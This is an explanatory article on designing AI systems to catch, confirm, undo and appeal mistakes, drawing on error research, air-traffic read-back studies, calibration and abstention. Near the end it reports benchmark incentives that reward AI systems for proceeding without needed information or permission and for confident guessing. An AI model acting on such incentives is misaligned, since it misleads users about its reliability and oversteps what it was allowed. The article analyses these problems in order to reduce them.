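# Fail-safe design for AI systems: catching, confirming, undoing and appealing mistakes

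## Why organisations design for mistakes

Fail-safe design for AI systems means building a system so that the mistakes of the AI inside it do little harm. Organisations do this because no model they can buy is always right. The designer assumes that some outputs will be wrong and works out who or what will notice, and whether anyone can still stop or correct the mistake. People take similar precautions with each other. A receptionist who is unsure of a surname asks the caller to spell it, and a pilot repeats an altitude to the controller who gave it. In AI systems, the safeguards include a confirmation question before a payment, an undo button, and a form for contesting a blocked account.

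### The model as an unreliable component

Most current AI systems contain a machine-learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating such a model as an unreliable component, a part that may be wrong on any input, at unknown times and for unknown reasons. The engineer then has to make the whole system safe even though the model is unreliable. Kästner's running example is a driverless train whose model looks for obstacles in camera images. Sooner or later the model will miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there. Passengers can still be safe, because a fence keeps people off the track and pressure sensors stop the doors from closing on someone the model has missed.

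Engineers have long had mathematics for the unreliability of ordinary machinery. A steel axle breaks with a probability that depends on load and corrosion, and one axle's breaking has little to do with the next one's. Model errors don't follow this pattern. Kästner imagines an obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. That average is a fair description of the detector's reliability for nearly everybody, but it is worthless for a wheelchair user on the track. Running the same model again on the same image will usually produce the same miss.

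That detector is hypothetical, but real ones have milder versions of the problem. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which pedestrian detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Their own study tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. The detectors did worse on people whose lower body was hidden and on people seen from the side, as someone crossing in front of a car typically is. Better models do help, since the detector with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest gaps between groups.

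Builders can't simply list an AI system's errors and fix them, because a learned component lacks the written specification that each component has in conventional engineering. Its training data serves as the specification instead. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that no one can collect data for every possible combination of inputs, so this specification is always incomplete. Training also tends to achieve a low average error rate by accepting worse results on rare cases. Adding a second model to detect unfamiliar inputs helps, but it can miss some, because a new kind of object may differ from the known kinds in a respect that never varied in the training data.

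Human intuition about which cases are difficult is also a poor guide to where AI systems will fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. Across types of task, model accuracy tended to be lower where human accuracy was higher (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images.

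The same benchmark shows how errors cluster. Its questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but when they had to answer all four variants correctly on all four tries, sixteen answers in total, their average dropped to 85.8%. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again would expose only the second kind of failure. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused hardly any trouble. Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that had tripped up at least one model, so these percentages overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, but the unevenness carries over.

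*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if its users cannot tell where it is reliable. A list of known failures would also soon go out of date. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on one set of rule-application problems rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April, under the same model name and with no announced version change. A company that had built its checks around the March failures would have been checking for the wrong mistakes in April.

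A model's own confidence only partly identifies its bad answers. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested how well decision models, which return a verdict with a probability instead of written text, judge whether passages contain errors such as false claims or contradictions. The models were overconfident, meaning that they were right less often than their probabilities implied, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the rest. The probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well, so an organisation that reviewed only the least confident verdicts would still miss errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern in question-answering by models from six laboratories, where 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. A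 provisional re-scoring of disputed answers lowered that share to about half.

Safeguards built for today's error rates may still be needed as models improve, because removing them responsibly depends on models being consistent and predictable. Accuracy has risen quickly, but *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that 18 months of accuracy gains brought only modest gains in consistency and predictability.

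### Misunderstanding, non-understanding and safe failure

Research on spoken dialogue distinguishes two kinds of error, and the distinction applies well beyond speech. In a **misunderstanding**, the listener or system forms a wrong interpretation without detecting the error. For example, a telephone booking system interprets "Thursday morning" as "Friday morning" and searches the wrong day. In a **non-understanding**, the listener or system fails to form a usable interpretation and detects the failure. For example, a caller says "erase reservation" to a system whose grammar contains only "cancel" and "delete", and the system asks the caller to repeat the request. Both examples come from *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005), a study that recorded 46 people using a system that reserved conference rooms. Of 8,278 user turns, 17.0% ended in non-understanding and 13.5% in misunderstanding.

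Non-understandings and misunderstandings call for different remedies. Gabriel Skantze's thesis chapter *Miscommunication and error handling* observes that a listener notices a non-understanding at once but may notice a misunderstanding only several turns later, or never. The chapter also counts it as a non-understanding when the listener has a possible interpretation but too little confidence to settle on it. Designers can therefore turn some misunderstandings into non-understandings by requiring more confidence before the system proceeds, though the system will then question more users it had understood correctly. Requiring more confidence doesn't help with errors made with high confidence. Some of these become what Google PAIR's design guide *Errors + Graceful Failure* calls background errors, which neither the user nor the system notices, such as a wrong search result that looks right.

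Once something has visibly gone wrong, the question becomes what state the system ends up in. Engineers use three terms for this.

- **Fail-safe** means designed so that a failure leads to a state that does little or no harm. If the software that reads a train's door sensor stops responding, the door stays open.
- **Fail-operational** means designed to keep essential functions running after a failure, because stopping is itself dangerous. A car with electronic steering has two steering motors, so that one can still turn the wheels when the other cuts out.
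- **Graceful degradation** is a planned reduction in function or speed that keeps a system safe and useful after a fault. A driverless train that loses its laser sensor carries on with cameras alone, more slowly and at a greater distance from possible obstacles.

The term "fail-operational" is used in different senses. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reserves it for systems that keep their full normal performance after a fault, and calls anything less "fail-degraded". The broader sense, in which a minimal level of service is enough, goes back to the real-time systems literature. Under either definition, a system can be fail-safe for one fault and dangerous for another, so calling it fail-safe means little without naming the fault.

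### Five points at which to stop an error

Designers can put a safeguard at any stage between the input that triggers an error and the harm the error does to a person.

| Point | What the safeguard does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On input | Checks whether the input is of a kind the model can handle | A camera image is very dark or blurred, so the train does not rely on its obstacle detector |
| Before the action | Holds the action back until a further check or a person confirms it | A bank asks a cardholder whether a suspicious payment was genuine |
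| During the action | Watches the effects and intervenes | A motion sensor registers that the train is leaning too far in a curve, and a separate controller brakes |
| Just afterwards | Lets the user reverse the result | A resident overrides a thermostat that has chosen the wrong temperature |
| On appeal | Lets an affected person request a review | A marketplace blocks a seller as a bot, and the seller uploads an identity document |

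The examples are lightly adapted from Kästner. Further down the table, the evidence gets better but the harm gets harder to avoid. A check on the input happens before anyone can see how the model will respond to it. By the time of an appeal, the consequences are clear, but the seller has already lost some days of trade. Some harm cannot be reversed at all, such as the death of a passenger in a train collision.

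The safeguards in the last two rows also work only if somebody notices the mistake. They don't correct background errors, because nobody undoes a result that looks right. That is one reason to spend money on the safeguards in the earlier rows, even though they interrupt people whose requests were fine.

### How many errors get through

A short formula shows what a series of safeguards achieves. Let p be the share of decisions that the model gets wrong, and let d1 be the share of those errors that the first safeguard catches, d2 the share that the second catches, and so on. The share of all decisions that are still wrong at the end is

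p × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × (1 − d3) × …

In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. A detector catches 50% of the errors, leaving 100. A confirmation question catches 40% of those, leaving 60. Appeals correct 8% of the 60, leaving about 55. Together the three safeguards remove nearly three quarters of the errors, but appeals account for only about five of them. Halving the model's error rate to 1% would have removed as many errors as adding the detector did.

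The formula holds only if an error that slips past one safeguard is no more likely than any other error to slip past the next. Suppose the three safeguards in the example, each tested separately on all 200 errors, catch 100, 80 and 16 of them respectively. If the detector catches everything that the other two can catch, 100 errors survive instead of the 55 the formula predicts. If no two safeguards catch the same error, only 4 survive, even though the catch rates are the same.

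The gap widens with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together once in ten cases, and nine of the techniques add nothing. The failures of safeguards built from AI models often overlap, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

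Kästner calls it dangerous to reason about model errors as if they were random, and a formula that multiplies averages makes it easy to do that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concedes that the assumption that safeguards fail independently does not hold in practice. For instance, a filter on outgoing text adds no protection against requests in Telugu written in Latin letters if neither it nor the filter on incoming text can parse them. The book still defends the formula as a starting point, and applies it in a way that addresses much of Kästner's concern. It calculates separately for each kind of request and enters a zero for any safeguard that cannot catch that kind. In its worked example, one access control catches 98% of unauthorised retrievals and 0% of everything else. That control would look mediocre if averaged over all requests, but the separate rows show which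 dangers have one working safeguard and which have none.

Organisations can also avoid the assumption by measuring each safeguard only on the errors that the earlier ones let through. The 40% for the confirmation question then means that it caught 40 of the 100 errors that got past the detector. This takes more work because someone has to find those errors first, and the result holds only while the mix of errors stays the same.

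The formula does not count false alarms. If the invented detector also flags 10% of the 9,800 correct decisions, it raises 980 false alarms to catch 100 errors, so about ten in every eleven flags are unnecessary. The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a clumsy suggested email counts as much as a missed pedestrian. For the wheelchair user in Kästner's example, a second camera model trained on the same images may well have a catch rate of zero, however good its average, whereas the pressure sensor in the door does not depend on what any camera model can recognise.

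## How people catch mishearings by repetition, spelling and read-back

People have long guarded against mishearing each other by asking again, spelling names and repeating instructions back. The catch rate in the formula above can be estimated for instructions repeated over the radio, because researchers have recorded pilots and controllers at work and counted the errors.

### Repair in conversation

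Linguists call it **repair** when one person signals trouble with something the other has said and the other fixes it. *Formats for other-initiation of repair across languages* (Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer, 2014) gives an example from an American conversation. One speaker mentions that Sibbie's sister has had a baby boy. The listener asks, "Who?" The speaker answers, "Sibbie's sister." The listener says, "Oh really?" and the conversation continues.

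When the listener asks "Who?", the speaker can tell that the listener heard the sentence, recognised that it was about a person, and missed only which person. So the speaker repeats two words and leaves out the part about the baby. If the listener had said "Huh?", the speaker would have learned only that the listener had heard something.

Understanding can fail at several levels. A listener has to notice that someone is speaking, make out the words, work out what they mean and grasp what the speaker wants. Each level depends on the ones below it, so a precise question rules out many possible causes of trouble, while "Huh?" rules out hardly any. In a conversation in Murrinh-Patha, a language of northern Australia, a woman who is hard of hearing says "Aa?" after two people have talked at once. The speaker treats this as a hearing problem and repeats her own sentence word for word.

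*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people everywhere do this. The researchers filmed relaxed conversation among families and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They took ten-minute segments from as many different conversations as they could and marked every request for repair. They found 2,053 requests in 48.5 hours, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The next request nearly always came within five minutes of the last.

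Three kinds of request made up 92% of the total in the average language, and most of the rest combined two of them.

| Kind of request | Example | What the original speaker typically does | Average length of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeats the whole utterance | 3.7 characters |
| Question about one part | "Who?" | Repeats or clarifies that part | 10.4 characters |
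| Candidate to confirm | "She had a boy?" | Says yes, or corrects it | 13.0 characters |

These methods all depend on the listener noticing a problem. An open request or a question about one part resolves a non-understanding. Offering a candidate can also reveal a misunderstanding, but only if the listener has enough doubt to offer one. A listener who is confidently wrong asks nothing, and no one can tell from the recordings how often that happened.

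### Why people ask the most specific question they can

The easiest thing for a listener to say is always "Huh?", which leaves the other person to work out what went wrong. People mostly avoid such open requests when they can ask something more specific. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that about 39% of requests were open when nothing in particular was interfering. The figure rose to 78% when there was noise, and to 76% when two people had talked over each other or the listener was busy with something else. In those conditions the listener may have caught too little to ask a more specific question. When a first request failed and the listener had to try again, the chance of an open request fell below 20%.

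The researchers measured each person's effort by the length of what they said. A listener who asks "Huh?" says one syllable and the speaker has to repeat the whole utterance, whereas a listener who asks "She had a boy?" says most of the words and the speaker only answers "Yeah". The balance of effort shifted in the same direction in every language. Whichever kind of request people used, the request and the answer together were on average about as long as the utterance they repaired. Correcting a mishearing that somebody notices therefore adds roughly the length of one turn to the conversation.

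Dingemanse and colleagues see some altruism in asking a specific question, since listeners take on work they could have left to the speaker. That may be right, but listeners also have a selfish reason to be specific, because a precise question is less likely to get the same unintelligible sentence in reply.

### Spelling alphabets

Guessing a candidate works because conversation is predictable. A listener who catches "Sibbie's s—" can fill in the rest. A surname, a booking reference or a navigation point can't be guessed this way, and reading out the letters may not help much. In English the names of B, C, D, E, G, P, T and V all rhyme. Most of them differ only in a brief opening consonant, which is the part of the sound that a poor line or a noisy cockpit is most likely to hide.

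A spelling alphabet replaces each letter's name with a whole word, so B, D and P become Bravo, Delta and Papa. This adds redundancy, meaning more signal than the message needs, so the listener can miss part of a word and still identify the letter. A listener who misses the first consonant of each word still hears "-ravo", "-elta" and "-apa", which are easy to tell apart. Because both people know the list, the listener only has to choose among 26 words instead of every word in the language.

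Small gains in accuracy on each letter add up over a long name. Suppose a listener gets each letter right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all five letters of a name right is then 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 99% per letter, it is about 95%. But spelling with code words takes longer than saying the name. The navigation point COBAD takes two syllables to pronounce and ten to spell as Charlie Oscar Bravo Alfa Delta.

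The spelling alphabet that pilots now use took several years and one failed version to produce. During the Second World War, American and British forces used a list that began Able, Baker, Charlie, but many of its words contained sounds that speakers of other languages found hard. After the war the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, worked with Jean-Paul Vinay, a linguist at the Université de Montréal, to find words that English, French and Spanish speakers could all pronounce and recognise. Civil aviation began using the new list in November 1951. Users soon confused Delta with Extra and Nectar with Victor, and some went back to the wartime list.

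The British and American governments ran most of the further tests, with speakers from 31 countries. Researchers at Ohio State University, working for the US Air Force, found that noise mostly worsened existing confusions between similar words rather than creating new ones. The testers also had to judge each word alongside the others. On its own, "Football" is easier to recognise than "Foxtrot", but "Foxtrot" did better in longer messages. ICAO changed only five words in the final version, which took effect in March 1956: Coca became Charlie, Metro became Mike, Nectar became November, Union became Uniform and Extra became X-ray.

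A spelling alphabet helps only when someone decides to use it. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) studied 51 hours of radio traffic between pilots and the US centres that control aircraft between airports. Pilots asked controllers to repeat or confirm something 112 times, and about two thirds of those requests involved the name of a navigation point or a control facility. They recommend that controllers say such names twice and, if necessary, spell them out.

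### The read-back loop in air traffic control

Asking again and spelling both depend on someone suspecting a problem. A **read-back** can also catch mishearings that no one suspects, because the receiver repeats every instruction for the sender to check. If a pilot unknowingly mishears an instruction, the pilot reads back the wrong one, and the controller who gave it can hear the mistake.

The loop has three steps. The controller addresses an aircraft by its call sign (the name that identifies the flight on the radio) and gives an instruction. The pilot repeats the instruction and adds the call sign. The controller checks this read-back against the instruction and, if they differ, gives the instruction again for the pilot to read back. A controller's failure to correct a wrong read-back is called a **hear-back error**.

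*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) includes a transcript from New York's Kennedy airport in which a controller told a pilot to cross runway 31 left and then change to the tower's frequency. The pilot read back runway 13 left. The controller repeated the entire instruction, and the pilot read back 13 left again. The controller then left out the frequency and said "three one left" twice, and the pilot apologised and got it right. The shorter correction, like "who?" in conversation, showed which part was wrong.

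Air traffic controllers often accept imperfect read-backs. Chen and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reviewed 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at Kennedy airport and found that the controllers required a correction in only three. They accepted items in a different order and taxi instructions without "left" or "right". When a controller handed an aircraft over to a colleague, even "See ya" was an acceptable reply. But US rules specifically require controllers to obtain a read-back of instructions to stop short of a runway. Even so, in a separate set of recordings, pilots read back only 199 of 220 such instructions in full. In 12 they left out either the runway or the instruction to stop, and in nine they left out both. Controllers obtained the missing read-back in five of those nine.

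Pilots also skip read-backs, because each one takes up time on a frequency that other aircraft need. In *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1994) examined 48 hours of tape from ten US control towers. Pilots gave a full read-back to 28% of the controllers' messages and a partial one to 37%. They answered most of the rest with only a short acknowledgement such as "roger" or a click of the microphone. Those replies confirm that a message arrived, but the controller can't tell from them whether the pilot heard it correctly.

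### How many wrong read-backs controllers correct

Cardosi's tapes contained 8,444 substantive messages and only 19 wrong read-backs. Controllers missed seven of the 19, or 37%. Her related studies found similar error rates, at most about 1%, in other parts of the system. The share of errors that controllers corrected varied more. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, put it at 89% between airports, 63% in towers, 60% in approach control (which guides aircraft near an airport) and 50% on ground frequencies. For towers and ground control together, Chen and colleagues use 40% as the uncorrected share.

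The results of a later study of approach control at first seem very different. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) analysed about 50 hours of radio traffic from five of the busiest US facilities. About 6% of read-backs contained an error, and controllers left 665 of the 723 errors (92%) uncorrected.

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Cardosi counted a read-back as wrong when the pilot said something different from the controller, but did not count a partial read-back as an error. Prinzo and colleagues also counted omissions. Under their rules, a pilot told to turn left to a heading of 210 degrees made an error by answering "two one zero", which omits the word "heading", or "two hundred and ten degrees", which substitutes one standard wording for another. In their study between airports, 71%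 of read-backs were faulty under these strict rules, but only 4.0% contained a substitution or a transposition. Nearly all the omissions were of words like "point" in a radio frequency.

The approach-control report breaks its errors down by type, so it is possible to recount them under narrower definitions.

| What counts as an error | Errors | Errors per 100 messages | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
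| Everything, including omissions | 723 | 6.5 | 92% |
| Substitutions and transpositions | 262 | 2.3 | 81% |
| Wrong numbers only | 128 | 1.1 | 70% |

Prinzo and colleagues also scored the read-backs more leniently and got an error rate of 1.3%, close to Cardosi's figure. Differing methods therefore explain most of the gap between their estimates of how often pilots get a read-back wrong.

They don't fully explain the gap between the studies in how often controllers corrected mistakes. In the later study, even when the pilot said a wrong number, controllers corrected only 38 of 128 cases, leaving about 70% uncorrected. Cardosi's tower sample had only 19 errors, so the true uncorrected share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 59%, which is still below 70%. Workload may explain part of the remaining gap, since the later study used only the busiest periods, whereas half of Cardosi's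 tapes came from moderately busy ones.

A more charitable explanation is that controllers heard the wrong numbers and judged them harmless. In their 2009 report, Prinzo and colleagues similarly propose that controllers may save corrections for errors that could affect safety or the flow of traffic. The breakdown by type of error gives this only mixed support. Controllers corrected 17 of 42 wrong radio frequencies, but only 6 of 32 wrong headings and 4 of 13 wrong altitudes, although wrong altitudes are not generally harmless.

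One possible reason for that pattern is that a controller can see on the radar display that an aircraft is turning or descending wrongly and can still call the pilot, but a pilot who has tuned to the wrong frequency can no longer hear the controller. Prinzo and colleagues did not match their recordings to the display, so this remains a guess. If it is right, controllers notice some of the read-back errors they leave uncorrected. Around 1% of read-backs have wrong content. At and around airports, controllers leave between 37% and 70% of those errors uncorrected at the time, while Cardosi's figure for flights between airports is only 11%.

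Preventing the errors may be easier than catching more of them. In the approach-control study, pilots made errors in 3.8% of read-backs when the message dealt with one topic, such as a heading or a speed, and in 26% when it dealt with four. Cardosi and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which the same controller gave the same complex instructions at two speeds. The share of instructions that led to a wrong read-back or a request to repeat rose from 5% at 156 words a minute to 12% at 210.

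### From hear-back error to runway incursion

Most hear-back errors have no consequences. The pilot may have misspoken and then done the right thing, the controller may see the mistake on the display, or no other aircraft may be nearby. Chen and colleagues estimated that one in every 163,000 hear-back errors leads to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation. They made the estimate to judge the case for software that checks read-backs automatically.

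The estimate rests on a chain of assumptions:

- the United States has about 500 control towers, each using two frequencies;
- each frequency carries one wrong read-back an hour;
- controllers miss 40% of those;
- hear-back errors contributed to 129 incursions in six years.

Five hundred towers, each running two frequencies day and night for six years, give about 52.6 million frequency-hours. At one error an hour, that makes 52.6 million wrong read-backs, of which controllers miss 21 million. Dividing those 21 million by 129 gives 163,000.

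The calculation holds only if every tower is open around the clock and has as many errors per hour at 3 a.m. as at the evening peak. Many US towers close at night, and the rate of one error an hour came from recordings of fairly busy periods. Cardosi's own tower tapes contained seven hear-back errors in 48 hours. At that rate, the same calculation gives one incursion for every 59,000 hear-back errors, even if no towers close.

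The count of 129 is also uncertain. The researchers found that 10.7% of a subset of incursions involved read-back errors and applied that share to the full set. They also included only incursions that the authorities attributed to controllers, which leaves out any blamed on pilots. This omission and the night-time assumption both make hear-back errors look safer than they are. The true risk per error is still very small, but there are so many errors that even the original estimate implies about 21 incursions a year.

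### Read-back of medical results

Hospitals have borrowed read-back for urgent test results that a laboratory phones to a ward. In a study by Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004), laboratory staff at three hospitals asked whoever took the call to repeat the message. The staff caught 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%.

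Without the request, those errors would probably have gone into a patient's notes or a treatment decision. But the 3.5% rate includes only errors that the laboratory staff noticed, so listeners made mistakes at least that often. It doesn't measure the share of errors that read-back catches. To measure that, someone has to check recordings afterwards for errors that both people missed, as the aviation researchers did.

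### What a read-back cannot catch

A read-back checks whether the pilot heard what the controller said. If the controller said the wrong thing, an accurate read-back repeats the mistake. Cardosi and colleagues examined 386 reports that pilots and controllers had voluntarily submitted to a US aviation safety database. In 73 cases, 18% of the communication errors, controllers failed to notice their own mistake when the pilot read it back. In one case, a controller meant to give an aircraft a heading of 050 degrees but said 200, and the pilot correctly read back 200.

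The pilot in such a case has no reason to object, because the instruction sounds normal. Only the controller knows what it should have been, and the controller believes they said it correctly. Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to compare the read-back with their written notes on each flight instead of with their memory of what they said. The notes can expose the slip because the controller wrote them separately. The 18% is not a rate for everyday flying, since people mostly report errors that had consequences.

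Two people can also use the same digits to mean different things. A controller in the same collection told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took both numbers as headings, but the pilot meant altitudes of 31,000 and 27,000 feet, and the aircraft descended too close to another. Saying "heading" or "descending" would have exposed the confusion. Most omitted words do no harm, but occasionally one is the only clue that two people are talking about different things, which is the best argument for the strict scoring that makes the approach-control figures look so bad.

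A pilot may correctly read back an instruction meant for another aircraft. In Cardosi's study of tower tapes for the Federal Aviation Administration, a controller cleared one aircraft to land, but another accepted the clearance and read the landing instruction back correctly. According to the report, the two aircraft belonged to the same airline, were approaching the same runway and had the flight numbers 218 and 1018. A controller can catch this error only by checking the call sign as carefully as the instruction. Similar call signs were the most common contributing factor in the safety reports.

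The hardest errors to catch occur when people hear what they expect to hear. On the tower tapes, one controller told a pilot to change runway and land on 16 left. The pilot had been expecting 16 right and read back a clearance to land there. More listeners don't necessarily help. In the safety reports, an earlier controller had told one crew to expect runway 18 right, and the crew had recently landed at that airport during construction on 18 left. When the next controller cleared them for 18 left, everyone in the cockpit was wearing a headset, and they all heard 18 right. They made the same error because they shared the same expectation, much as two models trained on the same images may miss the same pedestrian.

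Controllers also come to expect correct read-backs, because almost all of them are correct, and may already be thinking about the next instruction. In one report, a controller and a trainee working heavy traffic caught one wrong altitude in a read-back but missed a second in the same sentence. A pilot may read back a doubtful instruction and trust the controller to object if it is wrong. Each then relies on the other's attention, so the check is weakest when both need it. Cardosi and colleagues tell pilots never to rely on the controller this way, and to ask when in doubt.

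Without a read-back, the controller loses the chance to catch a mishearing. A first officer asked permission to fly straight to a navigation beacon, and the controller answered "unable". The captain heard "when able", and the first officer replied with only the flight number. About a quarter of the errors in the safety reports involved a missing read-back, and in 29% of those the pilot had heard what they expected to hear. Experience is little protection. One pilot wrote that after 27 years of flying it was becoming easier to hear things that weren't there. Cardosi and colleagues propose that speakers draw attention to unexpected information. For example, a controller who has told a pilot to expect runway 23 left and then assigns 23 right should say the new runway twice.

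## How an AI system can detect that it may be wrong

An AI system needs some sign that it may be wrong before it can ask a question, decline to act or pass a case to a person. Designers mostly rely on four sources of evidence: the model's confidence, disagreement among repeated answers, tests for unusual inputs, and a separate checker that observes the output or its effects. Each misses some errors, so a designer who combines them also has to find out whether they miss the same ones.

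### Confidence and calibration

An AI system can attach a confidence number to each answer in two ways. The first is to compute it from numbers inside the model. An image classifier calculates a score for every label it can assign, and a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so an engineer can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". The second, simpler way is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model to write a percentage along with its answer. Voice systems have long used computed scores to decide whether to go ahead, confirm or ask again.

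The number works as a probability only if the system has good **calibration**, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, an engineer takes answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, groups them by confidence and counts the right ones in each group. Here are the results for two invented systems.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, system A | Right, system B |
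|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| 80% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 195 (65%) |
| 95% | 500 | 475 (95%) | 425 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 835 (83.5%) | 710 (71%) |

System A is perfectly calibrated. System B is overconfident, since only 85% of its "95%" answers are right. Its confidence is still informative, because answers with higher numbers are right more often, and an engineer could correct it by reading every 95% as 85%. Confidence that is calibrated but uninformative is harder to repair. If system A attached 83.5% to every answer, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but the number would not help find the 165 wrong ones.

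This kind of repair lasts only while the model and the mix of cases stay the same. Calibration is also an average over many predictions, and *Planning for Mistakes* warns that even a highly confident prediction can be wrong. The imaginary obstacle detector that misses wheelchair users could be well calibrated over all its images and still report an empty track with 99.99% confidence whenever a wheelchair user is on it.

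### Answering less often to be wrong less often

**Abstention** means declining to answer or act, or passing the case on, because of doubt. Suppose the operator of system A lets it answer only when its confidence is high enough. With no cutoff, it answers all 1,000 questions and gets 16.5% wrong. With a cutoff of 80%, it answers 800 and gets 10.6% of those wrong. At 95%, it answers 500 and gets 5% wrong. The strictest cutoff reduces the error rate by more than two thirds, but it also withholds 360 answers that would have been right. An operator who applies the 95% cutoff to system B will expect 5% of its answers to be wrong, but the actual rate will be 15%.

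The best confidence cutoff for answering depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and declining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%. At 90%, a 0.9 chance of gaining one point balances a 0.1 chance of losing nine. The cutoff falls to 50% if a wrong answer loses only one point, and to zero if it loses nothing, since even an unlikely guess can then only help the score.

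Many benchmarks use that last scoring rule. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call the result compliance bias, an incentive to go ahead without the information or permission an action requires. They cite an earlier finding that graders for web-browsing systems gave zero both to a system that stopped and to one that leaked a user's credit card. Developers who train for such scores have little reason to teach a model when to stop.

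Current models differ enormously in how often they decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. The firm measures guessing with what it calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

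In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the other 41%, so the figure doesn't mean that most of its answers are wrong.

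Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score that offsets right answers against wrong ones. From these figures, we can estimate where several models sit on the trade-off. The columns for right, wrong and declined are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
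| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

Gemini 4 Argon leaves half the questions without a full answer, and about one in 25 of its answers is wrong. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gets 17 more right than Gemini 4 Argon and 15 more wrong. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would miss that a smaller share of Claude Fable 5.2's answers are wrong than of Opus 5.5's. Fable 5.2 has the worst hallucination rate of the four models, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong because there are fewer questions it can't answer.

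How readily a model guesses does not depend only on how much it knows. On an older version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was only slightly more accurate. The rate can also vary with reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

### When a question is worth asking

A system in doubt often has a choice between declining and asking the user. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on four quantities:

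- *p*, the probability that the system is about to make an error;
- *L*, the loss if the error goes through;
- *k*, the chance that asking catches the error;
- *c*, the cost of asking, including the user's time and patience.

If the system goes ahead without asking, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks, it pays c for certain, and the errors that asking fails to catch still cost p × (1 − k) × L on average. Asking is cheaper when c + p × (1 − k) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to

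**ask when p × k × L > c**

Suppose an online shop's AI assistant orders replacement parts. A wrong part costs £40 to put right (L). Customers spot 75% of wrong parts when the assistant shows them the order (k), and each question costs the equivalent of 60p (c). If the probability of error is 5%, asking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.75 × £40 = £1.50, so the assistant should ask. At 1%, asking saves only 30p, so the assistant should place the order without asking. The break-even probability is c ÷ (k × L), or 2%.

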